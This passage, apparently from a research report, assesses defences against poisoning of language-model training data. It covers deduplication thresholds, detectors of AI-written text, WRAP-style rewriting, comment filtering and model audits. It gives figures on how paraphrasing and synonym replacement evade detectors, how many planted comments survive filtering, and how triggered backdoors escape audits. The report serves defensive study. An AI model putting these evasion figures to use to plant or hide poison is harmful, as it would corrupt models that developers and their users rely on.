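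The error rates depend on both the encoder and GPT-4o's judgement. One encoder the developers rejected was wrong about more than 40% of the pairs it scored as highly similar. If the encoder Zhao and colleagues used behaved like CuraWeb's, most pairs just above their 0.92 threshold would not have been duplicates.

### Independent reports and missed copies

These errors matter in news, where an update can resemble the original story but contain new facts. In *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale*, human reviewers counted two articles as duplicates only if both came from the same original article, so updates and different articles on the same story didn't count. The paper's neural network found ten times as many groups of duplicates as hashing did in 13 million online news articles. In a sample of 50 groups that only the network had found, 20% were wrong, and many of those were updated stories.

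Deleting independent reports can also help a false account. Suppose 100 newspapers each report that Harwick's lighthouse closed because the ferries had left, while ten sites carry reworded copies of a false claim that foreign agents paid the council. If a filter keeps only one page from each group, the true account loses its ten-to-one advantage.

Training an encoder to recognize duplicates makes it better at finding them. The same researchers scored each method by how closely its groups of articles matched those made by people, where 100 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance. Hashing scored 73.7. An encoder trained for general similarity of meaning scored 70, but further training on news duplicates raised its score to 91.5. Most of the differences between those articles came from cuts and scanning errors, so the scores may not apply to thorough rewording.

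Rewording can also push a copy below the threshold. For *PADBen*, a benchmark for detectors of AI-written text, Zha, Min and Shanu (2025) had a language model paraphrase 100 human-written texts ten times in succession. The average cosine similarity to the originals fell from about 0.92 in the early rounds to 0.87 by the tenth. A filter with a threshold of 0.90 would miss a typical text from the later rounds, although these figures come from a different encoder.

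Corpus size also complicates the choice of threshold. Kazdan and colleagues found that close neighbours become more common as a corpus grows, so a threshold tuned on a random million documents would delete a larger share of a billion. Abbas and colleagues tuned theirs on a tenth of the clusters instead of a tenth of the documents, which kept neighbours together and predicted the final corpus size well.

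Specialised subjects are also difficult, because their pages share so much vocabulary that independent texts can look like copies. For *ManufactuBERT* (2025), a model for the manufacturing industry, MinHash and semantic deduplication together removed about 80% of the manufacturing pages taken from FineWeb. Some of these were certainly copies, since FineWeb keeps the same page from different crawls, but the figure doesn't separate copies from independent pages about similar machines.

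The CuraWeb developers have used an embedding method on 8 billion documents, so computing demands are no longer the obstacle that Khan and colleagues described in 2024. In *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale*, one graphics processor (GPU) embedded 10 million articles in under nine hours and compared them in about three. At that speed, 8 billion documents would take about 7,000 GPU-hours to embed. If the documents were divided into 50,000 clusters and compared only within each cluster, the comparisons would add about 40 GPU-hours, plus the time needed to form the clusters. NVIDIA includes the method in its data-preparation software.

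None of these studies planted reworded text in a corpus and counted how much remained after filtering. Semantic deduplication removes more copies than n-gram matching alone, but no one has measured how much poisoned text it misses.

### Review by a language model

A language model can process two documents together to detect whether one is a rewrite of the other, which is usually more accurate than comparing embeddings made separately. Adding this step to the news experiment raised the score from 91.5 to 93.7, and the matcher that Yang and colleagues built this way found most reworded test questions. Both first used embeddings to narrow the search to a few likely pairs.

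The cost depends on how much text the model has to read. *DS@GT at LongEval* (2025), a paper on web search, gives a May 2025 price for Google's Gemini 2.0 of 10 cents per million input tokens, or $100,000 per trillion. At that price, reading the 52.7 trillion tokens left after deduplication in the Beam pipeline would have cost about $5.3 million.

But reading each page once wouldn't show which pages are copies of others. If the model compared each of 8 billion documents with its ten nearest neighbours, at 1,300 tokens per document, it would read about 200 trillion tokens, which would cost about $20 million. Prices have probably fallen since May 2025, and a developer could save most of the money by checking only pairs above a similarity threshold.

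It takes less compute to have a large model label a sample and train a small one to imitate it. For CuraWeb, GPT-4o labelled 500,000 documents, about one in 78,000 of the collection. The developers used those labels to train a 300-million-parameter model, which then scored every document on qualities such as coherence, safety and knowledge. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reports that annotating its pretraining corpus took about three days on eight GPUs, and that the annotations can be reused for models of any size.

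This kind of review still mostly judges how a document is written. The CuraWeb developers found that their small model rejected documents mainly for garbled text, broken sentences and noise, rather than for factual errors. A model that reviews one page at a time also can't detect that 249 other pages make the same claim. It could check the claim against what it learned in training, but that would help least with new events and obscure subjects, where an attacker faces the least competing text.

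### Detectors of AI-written text

Language models can easily reword text, so a developer might try to remove all AI-written text from the training data. Some detectors flag text that a language model can predict unusually well. Others are classifiers trained on labelled examples of human and AI writing.

Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, tested nine detectors on text from news, scientific abstracts and other sources. They set each detector to flag about 1% of unaltered human texts, then measured how much AI text it caught. They also ran the AI text through a paraphrasing model and, separately, a tool that replaced about a fifth of the words with synonyms. The table shows five of the detectors.

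| Detector | Unaltered AI text caught | After paraphrasing | After synonym replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 74% | 68% | 30% |
| Fast-DetectGPT, GPT-Neo version | 69% | 59% | 22% |
| Lastde | 41% | 18% | 9% |
| RADAR | 24% | 21% | 16% |
| RoBERTa classifier | 23% | 19% | 17% |

Paraphrasing weakened the detectors less than older studies suggest, because the paraphrasing model left its own statistical traces. Synonym replacement did much more to weaken detectors that measure predictability, since it swaps a language model's likely words for less likely ones. That much replacement would also get a copy past FineWeb's duplicate filter. The old spinning tools could therefore defeat both checks, although their awkward sentences might fail a quality filter.

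Detection at these rates would slow an attack but not stop it. If Binoculars caught 68% of paraphrased documents, an attacker who needed 250 in the corpus would need about 780 to reach the detector. The AI text in the test also came from models from 2024 or earlier. Paraphrasers built to evade detection do much better. Shill and Nandi cite one, trained by Ranganath and Ramesh, that cut the average detection rate to 0.1%.

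Rewritten human articles, the typical content farm product, are even harder to detect. Zha and colleagues tested 11 detectors, which often recognised AI text paraphrased by a model but failed on human text paraphrased by a model. Fast-DetectGPT's scores across the benchmark's five tasks ranged from 0.48 to 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. Much of the benchmark consists of single sentences, so the same detectors might do better on whole pages.

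False alarms can rise sharply on text that looks normal to a reader. When Shill and Nandi inserted invisible characters into human documents, one detector set to flag 1% of them flagged 98%. Removing the characters brought the rate back to 1%, so developers can fix this by cleaning the text first. Short texts are harder to deal with. RADAR flagged 61% of 50-word human texts, and the comments in Graf and colleagues' experiment were even shorter.

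Even an accurate detector of machine-written text would be a poor way to choose which documents to remove. If three quarters of a collection of 8 billion documents were human-written, a filter with a 1% false alarm rate would delete about 60 million of the human-written ones. It would also remove harmless pages whose writers had used a chatbot to correct their grammar. It would keep false articles written by people, including most of the Chinese state news that Waight and colleagues traced, much of which predates chatbots.

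Developers also add AI-written text deliberately. Nearly 16% of the pretraining mixture that Zhao and colleagues used consists of documents that a Llama model wrote from existing ones, for example by explaining code in plain language. In a comparison, adding these documents improved the model on all 19 benchmarks. A developer could run a detector only on web pages and exempt its own synthetic text, but this would help only if AI-written pages were worse or more dangerous than the rest, and AI authorship alone doesn't show that they are.

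### Rewriting the corpus before training

A developer can also use a language model to reword every page, including any poison. This approach became known through Web Rephrase Augmented Pre-training (WRAP), which Maini and colleagues proposed in 2024. WRAP rewrites noisy web pages in the style of better sources such as Wikipedia, so that a model can learn more from the same material. The documents that Zhao and colleagues generated are a recent variation that combines material from different fields.

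Paraphrasing training data is meant to improve the text, and any protection against poisoning is a side effect. Graf and colleagues tested for this protection on web pages with planted comments. They used at least 250 pages for each of four types of poison, and all the pages had already passed the quality filters. Following WRAP, they split each page into paragraphs of up to 225 words, had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each one in the style of Wikipedia, and joined the results.

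| Poison | What had to remain | Share of documents where it remained |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | The trigger and the gibberish | 1.2% |
| Repeating the user's instructions after a trigger | An exact repetition | 1.0% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Preference for one company over another | The claim | 65.3% |

This pattern arises because a faithful paraphrase keeps a text's meaning and changes its wording. A rewriting model will tend to drop random characters and triggers, which are arbitrary strings with no meaning to keep. A claim such as "Boeing is better than Airbus" is part of the text's meaning, so a more faithful paraphrase is more likely to preserve it.

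Some documents paired a trigger with harmful answers. After rewriting, the answers remained in 70% of these documents, but the trigger remained in only 6.7%. Rewriting would usually break the link between the two, but the developer would still be training on harmful text.

Rewriting removed about a third of the claims, perhaps because an encyclopedic style discourages open praise. This would make an attack only moderately harder. Getting 250 claims through both the filters and the rewriting would take about 9,700 comments instead of 6,300.

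Rewriting may also weaken the surviving claims by removing their question-and-answer format, which remained in only 34.3% of the company comments. When the poison had no question or answer labels in Graf and colleagues' training experiments, its effect on the largest model disappeared after instruction tuning. But a developer who makes several versions of each page would present the claim in several wordings, which helped Allen-Zhu and Li's models use what they had learned. Graf and colleagues didn't train a model on the rewritten pages, so the net effect is unknown.

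Some common safeguards on rewriting would also preserve false claims from the source. Zhao and colleagues had a model check that each generated document was faithful to its source, to remove invented content. A rewrite that corrected an error in the source could fail such a check. Their sources were mostly reference works and educational collections, where planted claims should be rarer than on ordinary web pages.

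Some poison does not depend on a visible claim or string. In *Phantom Transfer*, a study of fine-tuning, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found a poison that still worked after another model had paraphrased every sample.

Rewriting costs more than reading because the model must write a new version of each page. Gemini output cost 40 cents per million tokens in May 2025, so rewriting a trillion tokens at roughly their original length would have cost about $500,000, including the input. A developer that already plans to rewrite its corpus gets the protection against triggers at no extra cost, but the expense of rewriting is hard to justify for defending against false claims.

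### Separating comments and comparing crawls

Graf and colleagues propose several measures based on where text came from, but they didn't test them. One is to treat comments separately during text extraction, either by deleting them or by giving them their own filters, so that a comment is no longer filtered together with the article above it.

Finding visitors' comments looks technically manageable. The researchers already had to find and replace comments in saved pages to run their simulation, and 85% of the pages with comments used WordPress. But deleting everything that visitors write would also remove useful text. Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, consists almost entirely of such writing, and Zhao and colleagues included it in their training mixture. Separate filters for visitors' writing would keep useful answers, but they would have to judge very short texts, which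 provide little evidence for quality scores and AI detectors.

Another proposal is to give less weight to pages that let visitors post without an account. This would be simpler to apply, but it would also penalise good articles that have open comment sections.

Developers could also compare copies of a page from different crawls, such as Common Crawl's regular releases, and flag new comments as higher risk. Honest visitors also leave comments between crawls, so a flag would only be a reason to look more closely. The comparison also requires an earlier copy, which a content farm's new article doesn't have. None of these three measures would stop someone who publishes whole pages on a new site.

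Website owners could reduce the supply of poisoned text by requiring accounts, limiting how often people can post, or moderating repetitive comments. Graf and colleagues suggest that changes by a few large platforms would cover many sites. Model developers don't control whether sites adopt these measures, and content farm owners have no reason to cooperate.

### Auditing the trained model

If poison gets past every filter, a developer can still look for its effects in the trained model, and Draganov and colleagues tested several ways to do this. In one kind of audit, a language model questioned the suspect model at length and another model judged the conversation. In others, the researchers asked the suspect model directly about its preferences, or began its answer with a leading phrase and checked how it continued.

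These audits sometimes detected poisoning, but they worked less well when the behaviour depended on a trigger. The conditions were also fairly favourable to the auditor, since most of the fine-tuning sets consisted entirely of poisoned examples and many of the resulting models often named the promoted subject when asked for a favourite. A few hundred poisoned documents in a pretraining corpus could have a much weaker effect.

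An auditor needs to ask many questions on the right subject to detect a faint effect. In the largest model that Graf and colleagues trained, a shift of 2.6 points remained. Distinguishing that shift from chance would take about 1,500 independent questions, even if the auditor knew exactly how an unpoisoned model would answer. The auditor would also have to know which two companies to ask about.
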